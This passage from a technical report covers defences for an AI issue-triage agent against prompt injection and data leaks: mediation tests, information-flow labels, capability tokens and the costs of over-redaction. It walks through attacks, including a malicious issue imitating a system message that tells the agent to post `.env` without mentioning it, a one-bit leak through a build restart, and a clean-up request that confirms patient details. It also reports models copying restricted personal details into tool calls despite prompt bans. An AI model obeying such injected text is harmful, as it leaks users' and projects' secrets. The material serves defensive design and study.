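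The result depends on seven assumptions about the deployment. Two of them describe a chokepoint, where the model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor, and untrusted text enters the context only after the monitor allows the read. Dongol notes that the assumptions fail if an agent uses an unmediated browser or if retrieval carries memory from one session to the next. The triage agent does carry notes between runs. Its model also chooses each call as it goes, so the theorem does not apply to it, but its maintainers can still use the assumptions as a checklist.

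### Tests, and the numbers to record

The proofs assume complete mediation, so the maintainers have to test for it. They can use the test copy that produced the inventory and also log everything the chokepoint receives.

The first test sends a different marker string through each path in the inventory. A marker such as `TICKET-7F3K-04` identifies its path, and a summary is more likely to keep it because it looks like a ticket number. The maintainers then search the recorded requests for markers that the chokepoint never received intact. This measures coverage separately from the masking rules, since a marker is not a secret and the check should let it through. The maintainers should also record any path that the tests didn't exercise.

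Next, they run ordinary tasks and compare the tool messages in the requests with those in the chokepoint's log. The harness resends old messages on every turn, so they should count each message once, matching by call number and hash. Totals alone can mislead, because a message logged twice could offset one that was never logged.

In the third test, testers break the chokepoint while the agent is working. They kill it, make it raise an exception, delay it past its time limit, or have it return nonsense. They try each failure before a call, during a call and before the next model request, for twelve trials in all, and record whether any call ran or any result reached the model without a check. This test can expose a mistake described in *Agenra*, where a framework breaks complete mediation by logging the check's exception and then running the tool anyway.

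Finally, they keep a few deliberate bypasses in the project and confirm that each one makes the build fail. Without this test, someone could loosen a compiler setting and nobody would notice that the type no longer protects anything.

The table gives an illustrative result for the triage agent, with invented numbers, though the first row follows from the inventory. The inventory lists fifteen paths, one of which (tools hosted by the model provider) is not in use. Testing the other fourteen takes sixteen markers, because memory and sub-agent reports each have two routes. The first run uses only the original hook on successful tool results. The second uses a gate where the harness assembles requests, along with the `Checked` type, receipts and a model proxy that holds the provider's key.

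| Number to record | Target | Original hook | New design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers that reached the model without passing whole through the check | 0 | 10 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Tool messages in requests but not in the chokepoint's log | 0 | 61 of 520 | 0 of 534 |
| Crash trials in which an unchecked call or result got through | 0 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Deliberate bypasses that built successfully | 0 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

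The new design's remaining marker was inside an image, so the maintainers still have to withhold images or add a check that reads them. Of the two bypasses that still passed the build, one used a cast to label a plain string as `Checked`, and the other created a second model client. Both failed when the agent ran, because the string had no receipt and the second client had no provider key. The maintainers should still add build rules against unchecked casts and importing the provider's library elsewhere, so that developers learn of these mistakes before the agent runs.

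The tests found no unmatched messages out of 534. If the messages were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (3 divided by 534) at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to traffic like the test traffic. A path that the tests never used could still be open, so the maintainers should rerun the whole plan whenever the inventory or the harness changes.

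## Attaching labels to data and checking them before each action

Code at a call site often has to redact data or leave it intact before its later use is known. When `read_file` returns the project's settings, for example, the agent might use them to repair a configuration error or quote them in a public comment. Masking all the settings would prevent the repair, but the comment could leak any that were left unmasked.

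When tool calls share one path, the harness can wait to decide until the model requests a call that would send data out or change something. The chokepoint on that path labels each result as it enters the context, so at the time of the request the harness has the labels of everything the model has read, along with the call's destination. The code for `post_comment` could not make this decision alone, because it has no record of what `read_file` returned ten steps earlier.

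Labels suit data that the model may read but may share only with certain recipients. Passwords that must stay off the model provider's servers still need redaction before they reach the model.

Instructions in the prompt don't enforce that distinction reliably. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, gave five model configurations an invented customer's age, gender, income and occupation, and asked them to draft a product offer through a tool call. An untrusted memo claimed that the launch required those details. The prompt restricted use of the details in 90 sessions, and in 40 of those the model still copied at least one into the call. The strictest wording gave the ban priority over any memo, but the model still leaked details in 8 of 30 sessions. The researchers ran each combination of model, wording and pressure only once, so the rates are rough.

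### How two labels combine

Costa and colleagues start with two values for each property: public or secret for confidentiality, and trusted or untrusted for integrity. Data may move only towards the stricter value, so public text may go into a secret report but not the reverse. Likewise, a tool that accepts untrusted input also accepts trusted input, but some tools accept only trusted input.

The symbol ⊔, read "join", stands for the rule that the stricter value wins when the harness combines two items:

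```
public  ⊔ secret    = secret
trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted
```

The two properties give four possible labels, from (trusted, public) to (untrusted, secret). Neither (untrusted, public) nor (trusted, secret) is stricter than the other, and combining them gives (untrusted, secret).

"Secret" is too coarse when people share documents with different colleagues, so a richer label lists who may read the data. Suppose A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. A summary of both could reveal either, so only people on both lists may read it:

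```
{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}
```

If a summary draws on two documents and A has access only to the first, A can't read the summary because it may contain something from the second. A label that lists fewer readers is therefore stricter.

Lists of possible writers combine by union instead. If A, B and C could have written to the first document, and B, C and D to the second, any of the four could have influenced the summary, so its label is {A, B, C, D}.

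These rules also prevent leaks that involve no attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a user, Alex, who asks an agent to answer unread email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has also emailed Alex. Once the agent has read both messages, anything it writes is labeled with the people allowed to read both, {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco in, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could reply.

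The final label doesn't depend on the order in which the agent reads the messages. Reading more messages can shorten the list of readers but never lengthen it. After the agent reads enough mail from different people, Alex may be the only reader left, even if the agent's reply uses none of that mail.

### The tracked loop, line by line

Costa and colleagues built these rules into FIDES, a research agent whose name stands for Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System. Their simplest version adds labels to the ordinary agent loop:

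```
1   history = [instructions, task];  label = (trusted, public)
2   repeat
3       reply = model(history)                  # reply carries label
4       if reply is an answer: return reply with label
5       if not allowed(reply.tool, reply.arguments, label): stop
6       result = run(reply.tool, reply.arguments)
7       result.label = label ⊔ labels of all data the tool may read
8       give result.label to all data the tool may write
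9       append reply and result to history
10      label = label ⊔ result.label
```

- **Line 1** treats the developer's instructions and the user's task as trusted and public, unless the developer chooses another label.
- **Line 3** sends the whole history to the model, so the reply takes the label of the entire history.
- **Line 4** returns a final answer with its label, which lets the surrounding program decide who may see it.
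- **Line 5** checks a requested call before anything runs. The formal version stops the run on a violation. In the experiments, the model instead received a message about the refusal and could try something else.
- **Line 6** runs the tool.
- **Line 7** labels the result using both the request and the data behind the tool. If a stranger's issue supplies the search term for a private database, the result is untrusted and secret even if every record is accurate, because the stranger influenced which records came back.
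- **Line 8** covers stored data, such as the triage agent's notes, which keep their label for later runs.
- **Lines 9 and 10** add the result to the history and tighten the running label. No line in the loop ever relaxes it.

The model takes no part in line 5. Injected text can change which call the model requests but not the label, which the harness stores outside the context. The full version of FIDES also keeps restricted results out of the history by storing them behind references, so those results don't tighten the label.

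Lines 7 and 8 need a list of the data each tool can read and write. The list is short for `read_issue`, but for the shell it includes every file the process can open, so any shell result should get the strictest label among those files. Running the tests in a separate container makes the shell's list much shorter.

### Two rules for the check

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies for line 5:

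- **Consequential actions need trusted inputs.** If a tool has important effects, both the choice of tool and all its arguments must be trusted.
- **Data may go only to permitted readers.** A call may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the data.

If a developer enforces only the rule about readers, an injection can still trigger tool calls, but it can't send data to anyone who lacks permission to read it. For example, an injected instruction could forward the user's top email to someone already on the thread, but not to an outsider.

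If a developer enforces only the rule about trusted inputs, the agent can show confidential data to new people, but only when nothing untrusted has influenced the call. Deliberately relaxing a confidentiality label is called declassification, and researchers call this form robust because a stranger's text can't trigger it. If the developer enforces both rules, a call that sends data must have trusted inputs and an approved audience, which rules out many ordinary replies to strangers.

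Microsoft shows a compromise policy for posting to a Teams channel. The policy allows the message if the context is trusted. Otherwise, it fetches the list of channel members and allows the message if all of them may read the content. If some may not, it refers the decision to a person and lists the accounts that would gain access. The lookup happens at the time of the call, so it includes people who joined the channel recently.

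The same prototype puts labels on tool calls and results, using the metadata fields of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A label on an object applies to everything inside it except fields that have their own label, so a message's text can be labeled trusted even if the rest of the call is labeled untrusted. Programs that don't support labels can ignore the metadata fields. GitHub's MCP server attaches labels if the client requests them with a header.

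### A malicious issue, call by call

Microsoft based the labels in its Agent Framework on FIDES, and its announcement demonstrates them on an agent much like the triage agent. In the example, a stranger opens an issue about a failed macOS build and ends it with text that imitates a system message. There the stranger claims that a maintainer has approved access to the project's secrets, and tells the agent to post the contents of `.env` as a reply without mentioning the instruction.

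The developer has configured four tools:

- `read_issue` labels its result untrusted, and public if the project is public.
- `read_file` labels its result trusted and private.
- `post_comment` accepts only public data.
- `write_file` refuses to run if the context is untrusted.

If the model falls for the instruction, the run proceeds as follows:

| Requested call | Context before the call | Decision | Context afterwards |
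|---|---|---|---|
| `read_issue` for issue 42 | Trusted, public | Allow, since the settings permit this tool in any context | Untrusted, public |
| `read_file` on `.env` | Untrusted, public | Allow, since no setting forbids the read | Untrusted, private |
| `post_comment` with the contents of `.env` | Untrusted, private | Block, since comments must be public | Unchanged |
| `write_file`, if the issue had asked for that instead | Untrusted | Block, since this tool needs a trusted context | Unchanged |

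The labels stop the leak without detecting the injection. The framework would also block the comment if the agent had read `.env` on its own initiative and quoted it by mistake. With the example's settings, the framework asks for approval instead of blocking outright, and the request names the tool and the label that triggered it.

The example has two weaknesses that a builder should notice:

- The announcement begins by stating that the framework refuses to comment while untrusted content is in scope, but the settings shown don't do this. A triage agent couldn't work if they did, since every issue from a stranger is untrusted. The injected text can therefore make the agent post any public text it likes, including bad advice under the project's name.
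- `read_file` labels every file private, even though Microsoft gives the agent this tool so that it can quote source code. After reading any source file, the agent would need approval to comment. Labelling files by path would avoid this in a public project.

A person who approves a blocked call must also know exactly what the approval covers. Dongol compares two versions of an agent that needs a user's approval to send email. In one, each approval permits one use of the send tool, so an injected instruction can use it up by sending private data, and the monitor then refuses the reply that the user approved. In the other, the approval covers only the exact text, so the injection can't send anything else.

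Even then, someone who can time the messages may learn something, because the injected call goes through early if the private data happens to match the approved text. Dong and colleagues propose tying each approval to a hash of the complete call, so that changing any argument cancels the approval.

### Capabilities and the confused deputy

An approval that covers one exact call works much like a capability, the unforgeable token described at the start of this report. A capability restricts what an agent may do, unlike a label, which restricts where data may go.

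Capabilities address the confused-deputy problem, in which an attacker tricks a program into misusing permissions that the attacker lacks. *AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) credits the idea to a 1988 paper by Hardy. The triage agent is such a deputy because it can comment under the project's name and a stranger can't. If the tool accepts any request from the agent, an attacker only has to persuade the model to make one. If the tool instead requires a token for a specific issue, persuading the model isn't enough to reach other issues, because injected text can't produce tokens for them.

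Many frameworks check only whether the agent has a particular tool. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All let developers limit which tools are available, but none has a default check that decides whether a call's values are authorised and refuses the call if it can't tell.

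In a test with a simulated payment service, LangChain's normal code ran a request to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. The call was valid because the account number had the right format. Mellafe Zuvic's gate, ScopeGate, refused it because the number was not on a list that the operator had approved. An early version of ScopeGate checked payments against a maximum but let through the special value NaN ("not a number"). The fixed version requires a finite number within the permitted range.

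#### Tokens for single calls

Suresh and Gao's system, AgentCap, issues a token for each call:

1. The model requests a call and picks a purpose from a fixed list, such as paying a bill.
2. A policy engine checks the agent, the purpose, the arguments, and what the agent has already done in this session.
3. If every check passes, the engine signs a token that names the agent, session, action and resource. In the sample banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.
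4. A separate gateway verifies the token and forwards the call.

A hijacked model can state a permitted purpose, so AgentCap also checks where sensitive arguments came from. A payment fails this check if the recipient's account appears only in untrusted text, such as a description in a transaction record, but passes if the user also typed the account.

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with 949 attacked versions. The share of successful attacks fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o, and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. These figures come from single runs. Some of the attacks that still succeeded changed only the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls doesn't cover. Others used arguments that the policy didn't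 protect or fields that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

AgentCap also lowers an agent's trust score after each refused call. With the default settings, the score falls from 0.8 to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27, at which point the agent loses all its tokens. This limits an attacker who probes for gaps, but a faulty policy could also disable an agent that is behaving correctly by repeatedly refusing its calls.

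#### Tokens that expire or pass to sub-agents

A token can remain valid after the reason for issuing it has ended. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a coding agent that needs to edit a second file for part of a task. The paper's monitor, PORTICO, grants temporary access under a rule written in advance and withdraws it when the relevant tests pass. The model can request that PORTICO apply an existing rule but can't create a new one.

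A controlled comparison tested PORTICO against a system that issued the same grants at the same times but never withdrew them. Both systems completed the tasks equally well. When the agent tried to reuse old access, PORTICO blocked all ten attempts and the other system allowed all ten.

Sub-agents raise a similar problem, because a main agent might pass on more authority than a subtask needs. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent pass on only a narrowed copy of its own permissions. A sub-agent that formats a contract summary might receive permission to return text to the user, but not to contact an outside address. The sub-agent can't give its own helpers any permission it lacks. If the user cancels the task, the monitor revokes every permission derived from it.

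### What labels and capabilities each catch

Suppose the triage agent has a capability to comment once on issue 4127, and an injected instruction tells it to do something else. The table covers each method separately, with the labels configured as in Microsoft's example.

| What the agent tries to do | Labels | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Post the database password on issue 4127 | Block, since private data may not go into a public comment | Allow, since the token covers that issue |
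| Post public text on another project's page | Allow | Block, since the agent has no token for that page |
| Post a second comment on issue 4127 | Allow | Block, since the token covers one call |
| Post public text after a maintainer cancels the task | Allow | Block, if cancelling revokes the token |
| Overwrite a project file | Block, since the context is untrusted | Block, since the agent has no token for the file |
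| Post false advice on issue 4127 | Allow | Allow |

The maintainers need both methods, and neither checks whether a comment is true. Tran-Truong and colleagues measured part of this gap in five tests where a worker tried to send data after the user had cancelled its task. A simplified label check allowed all five attempts, while DelegateGuard blocked them.

DelegateGuard let 3 of 26 other attacks through, compared with 18 when the agent had no guard. All three were code-review attacks, in which the agent's legitimate output was a public comment.

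Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that some leaks of this kind are unavoidable if a monitor checks the agent, purpose, operation, labels and destination but not the text. If such a monitor permits a harmless public comment, it must also permit one that contains a secret when everything it checks is the same.

The proof applies only when the harmless text and the secret have the same labels. In the code-review tests, the embargoed vulnerability report was allowed to go to the public comment, and the untrusted worker could declare its own labels. In the triage agent, the harness assigns the labels and gives the settings file a different label from the issue, so a label check can distinguish them. If the maintainers gave public and embargoed bug reports the same label, the check couldn't distinguish them.

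### Leaks through the agent's choices

FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy. Take the sequence of operations that an agent performed in one run, and call their combined effect *g*. Now apply *g* to two copies of the stored data that differ only in their secrets. Explicit secrecy requires the public parts to be identical afterwards:

```
if public(d1) = public(d2), then public(g(d1)) = public(g(d2))
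```

The definition rules out copying a secret into a public place, but it doesn't cover the agent's choice of operations, because it applies the same *g* to both copies.

Suppose the maintainers add a tool called `restart_build`, which takes no arguments and changes a public status page. They consider it harmless, so they let the agent use it in an untrusted context. A stranger then files an issue telling the agent to read the password and restart the build only if the first letter is between A and M. The call contains no data, so the rule about permitted readers has nothing to check, but the stranger learns one bit from the status page. About 38 such questions would reveal a random password of eight lowercase letters.

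A stronger property, noninterference, would prevent this by requiring that nothing public depend on the secrets. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, since it would essentially mean disabling every tool with public effects once the agent has read anything secret. They note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a privacy tracker for Android phones, also enforce only explicit secrecy. Costa and colleagues' guarantee also excludes timing and the size of network messages. It doesn't cover the refusals that Chinaei studied either, since a refused call returns no data to label.

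An ordinary editing tool is enough for this kind of leak. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who lists true and invented facts about a patient on a shared page, then asks an agent with access to the real records to clean up the list. The agent deletes the false entries, and the remaining entries confirm the patient's details even though the agent never wrote anything confidential. A label check catches this only if the developer treats deletions on a shared page as outgoing data.

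Shim and colleagues' own defence, FlowSeal, intercepts every write. If the recipient is unknown, a separate model compares the proposed change with the protected records and returns "safe" or "blocked". In a test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, the clean-up attack leaked 34.7% of the sensitive items past an earlier defence and none past FlowSeal. FlowSeal's proof allows for mistakes by the separate model, which makes that model part of the trusted code.

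*Ghost in the Agent* gives a rough idea of how often label tracking misses information that travels through the agent's decisions. The paper reports that, in 40 test scenarios of this kind, FIDES flagged 17 and a new tracker called NeuroTaint flagged 37. NeuroTaint's own developers made the comparison, but it fits the limits of explicit secrecy, which doesn't promise to catch these flows.

### Matching values misses paraphrases

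Some monitors search each outgoing call for known sensitive values instead of keeping one label for the whole context. This avoids blocking a harmless comment just because the agent read a private file earlier, but it can miss sensitive information that the model has reworded.

*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) illustrates this with a confidential project called Titan. The original note is "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication". One rewrite refers to a "flagship project", and the next is only "Improved login security". A monitor that searches for "Titan" would flag the original but miss both rewrites.

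Dong and colleagues extend matching to conversions that a developer has registered in advance. If a function turns an income of $175,000 into the category "premium", their monitor treats "premium" as income data in calls where that use is forbidden. They acknowledge that the monitor still misses arbitrary paraphrases and unregistered calculations. In a replay of prepared calls, it blocked all 21 prohibited calls and allowed all three permitted ones. This shows that the matching code works, but not how it would perform on calls that a model writes freely.

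A label on the whole context survives paraphrasing because the harness applies it regardless of wording. The harness would block all three versions of the Titan note from a public page, but it would also block a harmless "thanks for the report".

Matching works best for values that must stay exact to be useful, such as passwords and account numbers, although an attacker can still encode them. The triage agent's maintainers can use the context label to control comments and keep the exact search for the database password as a second check.

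### The labels have to be right

All the decisions so far depend on the data being labelled correctly. A triage agent's most serious labelling mistake may come before its first tool call. FIDES normally treats the user's message as trusted, but a GitHub workflow may paste the text of an issue straight into the prompt, which would label a stranger's words as trusted. It is safer to put only the issue number in the prompt and have the agent fetch the text with `read_issue`, which labels it.

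Labels that depend on location can also be wrong. According to Microsoft, the GitHub server labels content from private projects as private and trusted. That is reasonable if only staff write there, but if a support tool copies customers' emails into a private issue tracker, the server will label text from outsiders as trusted.

Test results can hide this problem. When Costa and colleagues evaluated FIDES on AgentDojo, they labelled a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, which gave them a clear baseline. With their policies on, no real attack succeeded. But developers have no list of the fields that attackers will use. In *Ghost in the Agent*, FIDES missed 9 of 10 flows that began in a source marked as trusted or in a place without labels.

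Capabilities depend just as much on whoever grants them. Tran-Truong and colleagues changed only the permissions their monitor received. With the narrowest permissions, none of 45 attacks succeeded. Adding one outside address for convenience let 30 succeed. A wrong label can also block harmless tasks, and in one configuration it blocked all 45.

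## What it costs to redact content that was never sensitive

A redaction rule can miss a secret or mask harmless data. OpenClaw's February 2026 redactor masked `maxTokens`, a setting that only limits the length of a model's reply in tokens, because its rules covered every field with "token" in its name.

### The maxTokens fault

OpenClaw replaces every masked value, whatever its type, with the text `__OPENCLAW_REDACTED__`. A client that asked for a limit of 65,536 got that text instead of a number.

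When the control panel sends the configuration back, a restore step replaces each placeholder in a sensitively named field with the stored value. If no value is stored, the step rejects the change.

The same name patterns control masking and restoring, so the restore step should have recovered `maxTokens` too. But `config.set`, the method that saves a configuration, checked the type of every field before it ran the restore step. It rejected the save because `maxTokens` contained text instead of a number. These errors appear in OpenClaw's change log as "round-trip validation failures". A user whose configuration contained a token limit could hit the error while changing an unrelated setting.

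The type check prevented the placeholder from overwriting the limit, but it can't protect fields that contain text. The February code had two gaps that could have damaged such fields without an error:

- In the raw text of the settings file, the redactor masks known secrets wherever they occur. If a password and a username were both `admin`, it would mask both. The restore step only looks at fields with sensitive names, so a client that sent this text back would save the placeholder as the username.
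- The restore step matches the items of a list by position. If a user deleted the first of two accounts, the second would move up and receive the first account's password.

Two rounds of fixes followed. In OpenClaw's version 2026.2.12, the pattern matches "token" only at the end of a name, so it leaves `maxTokens` readable and still masks `accessToken`. However, it would no longer mask a `refreshTokens` field containing real credentials.

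The maintainers also kept a list of ten name endings to exempt from redaction. Nine were in lower case and the comparison was case-sensitive, so `maxtokens` never matched `maxTokens`. OpenClaw's fix, released in version 2026.2.15, ignores case. It also keeps the exemption for `passwordFile`, which contains the location of a password file, not the password.

The pattern list matched `maxTokens`, which isn't sensitive, but missed the Nostr key, which leaked until March. Making the whole list stricter or looser would have fixed one error and worsened the other. Declaring the field itself secret, as the maintainers later did for the Nostr key, avoids this tradeoff.

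### Most alarms are false when secrets are rare

A detector's recall is the share of secrets that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless strings that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

Suppose an agent's tool results contain 10,000 strings, of which 20 are secrets. The detector has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%:

```
secrets flagged  = 0.95 × 20     = 19
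harmless flagged = 0.01 × 9,980  ≈ 100
precision        = 19 / (19 + 100) ≈ 16%
```

About five of every six masks hide something harmless, even though the detector leaves 99% of harmless strings unmasked. Catching all 20 secrets would raise precision only to 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 66%.

Most of those masks do no damage, because the agent never needed the string. The losses still add up over a long run. If each tool result has a 1% chance of losing something the agent needs, the chance of at least one loss over 50 results is:

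```
1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%
```

One 1% figure is the share of harmless strings that the detector masks, and the other is the share of results that lose something the agent needed. If a result contains 100 harmless strings, the detector masks one on average, so a 1% loss per result means the agent needed about one in a hundred of the masked strings. The calculation also assumes that losses are independent, but in practice a bad pattern tends to hide the same field every time, so it makes some tasks fail on every attempt and doesn't affect others.

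### How accurate detectors are

Secret scanners have had low precision on real code. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) tested nine scanners on 818 code repositories with known secrets. GitHub's scanner had the highest precision, 75%, but found only 36% of the distinct secrets. Gitleaks, an open-source scanner, found 88%, but fewer than half of its 45,932 alerts were correct. Five of the nine tools had a precision below 7%. Newer versions may well do better, but *Argus* (2025) still reports 370 false alarms from the scanner TruffleHog and 635 from Gitleaks on ten popular GitHub repositories.

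Gitleaks did much better in a more recent test. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) used 400 planted secrets and 700 harmless strings. Gitleaks raised no false alarms, and its recall was 80% on one set of secrets and 90% on another. But because the test included only 700 harmless strings, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.43% (3 divided by 700) at 95% confidence. At that rate, Gitleaks would mask about 43 harmless strings in the 10,000 above, and at 80% recall it would catch 16 of the 20 secrets.

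In the same test, TruffleHog detected 67% of credentials that stood alone in a file, 83% of those next to a companion secret, and all of them when a file contained several. A tool result often contains a single credential with nothing around it, as when `openclaw config get` prints a bare token, so the scanner may perform worst at a chokepoint.

Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, compared four redactors on 100 invented résumés containing 900 personal details to remove and 600 job-related terms to keep. They counted both missed details and wrongly removed terms. Pattern matching alone caught 88.9% of the details. It missed the name of every reference, because no pattern describes a name. The other three redactors, which added a language-analysis model to recognise names, caught all 900.

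All four designs kept all 600 terms, but the model-based ones needed a list of exceptions. Without it, the model mistook "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person. The résumés all share one layout and cover one kind of job, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the designs would handle other unfamiliar words correctly.

Models score lower on harder documents. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan et al., 2026) tested 35 models on 200 documents, including forms, emails and medical records. Its score is the share of clearly sensitive items that a model covers, divided by a total that grows with each wrong redaction, so 1 is perfect. The strongest language models, using file-editing tools, averaged 0.71, and the best small specialised model reached 0.58.

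Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what to redact. Brynjólfsson and colleagues asked 85 people to redact the same kinds of text. They covered 89.4% of the clearly sensitive items and left 94.1% of the safe text alone. When an item's sensitivity depended on context, they covered 47.7%, and some people redacted nearly all such items while others redacted hardly any. A phone number, for example, is harmless in a public directory but sensitive in a medical record. A detector's false-alarm rate for such data therefore depends on whose judgement the testers adopt, and an organisation has to decide this before measuring that rate.

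### What masking does to the model's work

The damage from redaction depends mostly on whether the task needs the hidden content. *PII-Bench* (2025) tested this with 200 descriptions of users and questions about them. When the researchers masked all personal data, GPT-4o's answers scored 0.52 for usefulness, a measure based partly on how closely they matched the answers to the unmasked text. Masking only the details irrelevant to the question raised the score to 0.89, but protected 83% of the personal data instead of all of it.

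Agents show a similar effect on a smaller scale. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studied a research agent that reads private documents and searches the public web, where its queries can reveal what it has read. With a filter that removed only names that had already appeared in the private documents, the agent completed 57.5% of its chains of questions and had a leak rate of 2.0%. A filter that removed every name from every query lowered the leak rate by 0.9 percentage points, to 1.1%, but also lowered the completion rate by 4.9 points, to 52.6%.

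*RedacBench* (2026) tested eleven language models as redactors. For every pairing of model and method, removing more sensitive information left the text less useful. The best pairing removed only 80.9% of the sensitive information.

*LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to original and redacted prompts. A judge model preferred the answer to the original prompt in 78% of 50 cases with personal data and 80% of 50 cases with secrets. If redaction made no difference, the figure should be near 50%. The models that wrote and judged the answers were small, and a preference for one answer does not mean the other was wrong.

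Some evidence also suggests that redaction can do little harm to task performance. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) tested teams of agents that pass summaries to one another and found that redaction by fixed rules left their task success essentially unchanged. Its scenarios separate the facts needed for the work from the sensitive ones, which no downstream agent was supposed to receive, so a rule that hides only sensitive facts removes nothing the agents need. *Redakto* (2026) also reports that its redacted text stayed useful across a variety of text tasks.

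Redacting screenshots produces both errors. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,080 screenshots from agents that operate phones and computers. On average, eight models located 52.9% of the private items on Android screens and only 13.5% on PC screens. The study also masked the private regions and compared each agent's plans with those it made from unmasked screens. On Android, the strongest commercial models kept much the same plans, while the plans of models built specifically for operating screens changed more. The test replayed recorded sessions, so it measured changes in plans, not failed tasks.

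Nearly all of these studies mask sensitive data. They show how much is lost when a rule hides something the model needs, and that loss is the same whether or not the rule should have hidden it. They don't show how often a rule hides harmless content in a real agent's tool results, so each developer has to measure that.

### How the damage reaches the user

The simplest harm is a wrong answer. Suppose someone reports that a chatbot's replies stop mid-sentence, and the triage agent reads the settings to find out why. The cause is a `maxTokens` value of 200, which the redactor has hidden. The agent may blame the network instead, and a reader of its comment couldn't tell that part of the evidence was missing.

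*SlotGuard* (2026) notes that agents can mistake placeholders for missing values. An agent that does this may repeat the call or print the whole settings file in the shell. If the masking covers only the first tool, the shell prints the harmless setting together with the real passwords, so the unnecessary redaction causes a leak. If the masking covers every tool, the agent keeps getting the same placeholder and may use up its remaining steps.

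Redaction can do lasting damage to files. *SlotGuard* also describes agents that copy placeholders into commands, web addresses and configuration. If the triage agent reads a masked settings file, corrects one line and saves the whole file with `write_file`, the placeholder replaces every value that the redactor hid. OpenClaw's maintainers could build a step to restore the hidden values because they controlled how one known format was read and written. A general file tool has no such step, and the damage may go unnoticed until another program reads the file. At a minimum, the gate before each call should refuse any write that contains the placeholder.

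People who lose work to false alarms may turn the protection off. The 2023 comparison of scanners asserts that low precision makes a tool unusable, though it did not study how developers respond. If 10% of users disable a detector with 99% recall, it catches 89% of secrets across all users, fewer than a detector with 95% recall that everyone keeps on. The 99% detector loses its advantage once about 4% of users have turned it off.

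Frequent masking can also create false confidence, because someone who sees a hundred placeholders in a log may assume the filter has removed everything sensitive. Agyemang and colleagues tested text that identifies people indirectly, such as a mention of the finance chief whose wife works for a competitor. After redaction, a small judge model could still identify the person or organisation in 95% of 20 samples, the same rate as without redaction.

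### One bad pattern on every path

A bad redaction rule at a chokepoint affects every tool. Suppose a pattern hides needed content in 1% of results, and a run has 50 results, 2 of them from the settings tool. If only the settings tool applies the pattern, the run has about a 2% chance of losing needed content at least once. If the chokepoint applies it to all 50 results, the chance is 39%.

The true difference could be larger, because developers usually write a pattern with one kind of data in mind. Masking every field with "token" in its name makes sense for chat settings, but in a compiler's source code, where a token is a word or symbol in a program, the same rule could mask part of nearly every file. A shared component should therefore apply field-name rules only to structured settings, and use the exact search for known secrets everywhere.

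Labels on the whole context have a similar cost, since one private file can block harmless comments for the rest of a session.

The shared path also makes the cost visible. Because every redaction happens in one component, that component can record the rule, the tool and the field name each time, without recording the value. The maintainers can then take three measurements:

- They can estimate precision by reviewing a random sample of masked strings, in a place where they are allowed to see secrets. If 16 of 100 sampled masks are correct, the true precision is probably between 9% and 23%.
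- They can estimate recall by planting fake credentials in tool results, since a review of masked strings never turns up the secrets that the detector missed.
- They can estimate the harm by running the same tasks with a rule on and off, using a copy of the system without real credentials, and comparing completed tasks and repeated tool calls.

Sorting the masks by the rule that triggered them usually shows which rules to fix first. *Argus* reports that a few rules caused most of TruffleHog's false alarms. The maintainers can fix or remove those rules without weakening the rest.

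A shared path also makes corrections quicker. OpenClaw's developers kept the list of sensitive names in three places in the program, so the first `maxTokens` fix required the same edit in all three. On a shared path, one edit would reach every tool, but so would a careless exemption. Each change therefore needs tests for both wrongly masked values and exposed secrets. The first `maxTokens` fix included tests that `maxTokens` and `contextTokens` come through while `apiKey` and `accessToken` stay masked.

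Correcting a redaction rule doesn't restore text it has already removed. The saved conversation contains only the placeholder, so the harness has to run the tool again, and by then a log or web page may have changed.

### Choosing a threshold

Many detectors give each string a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which the harness masks the string. A lower threshold catches more secrets but raises more false alarms. The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed secret does compared with a false alarm.

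Let *L* be the cost of a leak, *F* the cost of a false alarm, and *p* the probability that a string is secret. Masking is worthwhile when the expected cost of leaving the string visible is higher:

```
p × L > (1 − p) × F
p > F / (F + L)
```

For the triage agent, suppose one wrongly masked string in 50 causes a failed run that costs $50 of a maintainer's time, and the others cost nothing. A false alarm costs $1 on average. If a leaked test password costs $300 to replace and investigate, the harness should mask any string with more than a 1 in 301 (about 0.33%) chance of being secret.

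The table compares three settings of one detector on the same 10,000 strings, using invented recall and false-alarm rates. The last three columns give the total cost of leaks and false alarms, each assuming a different cost per leak.

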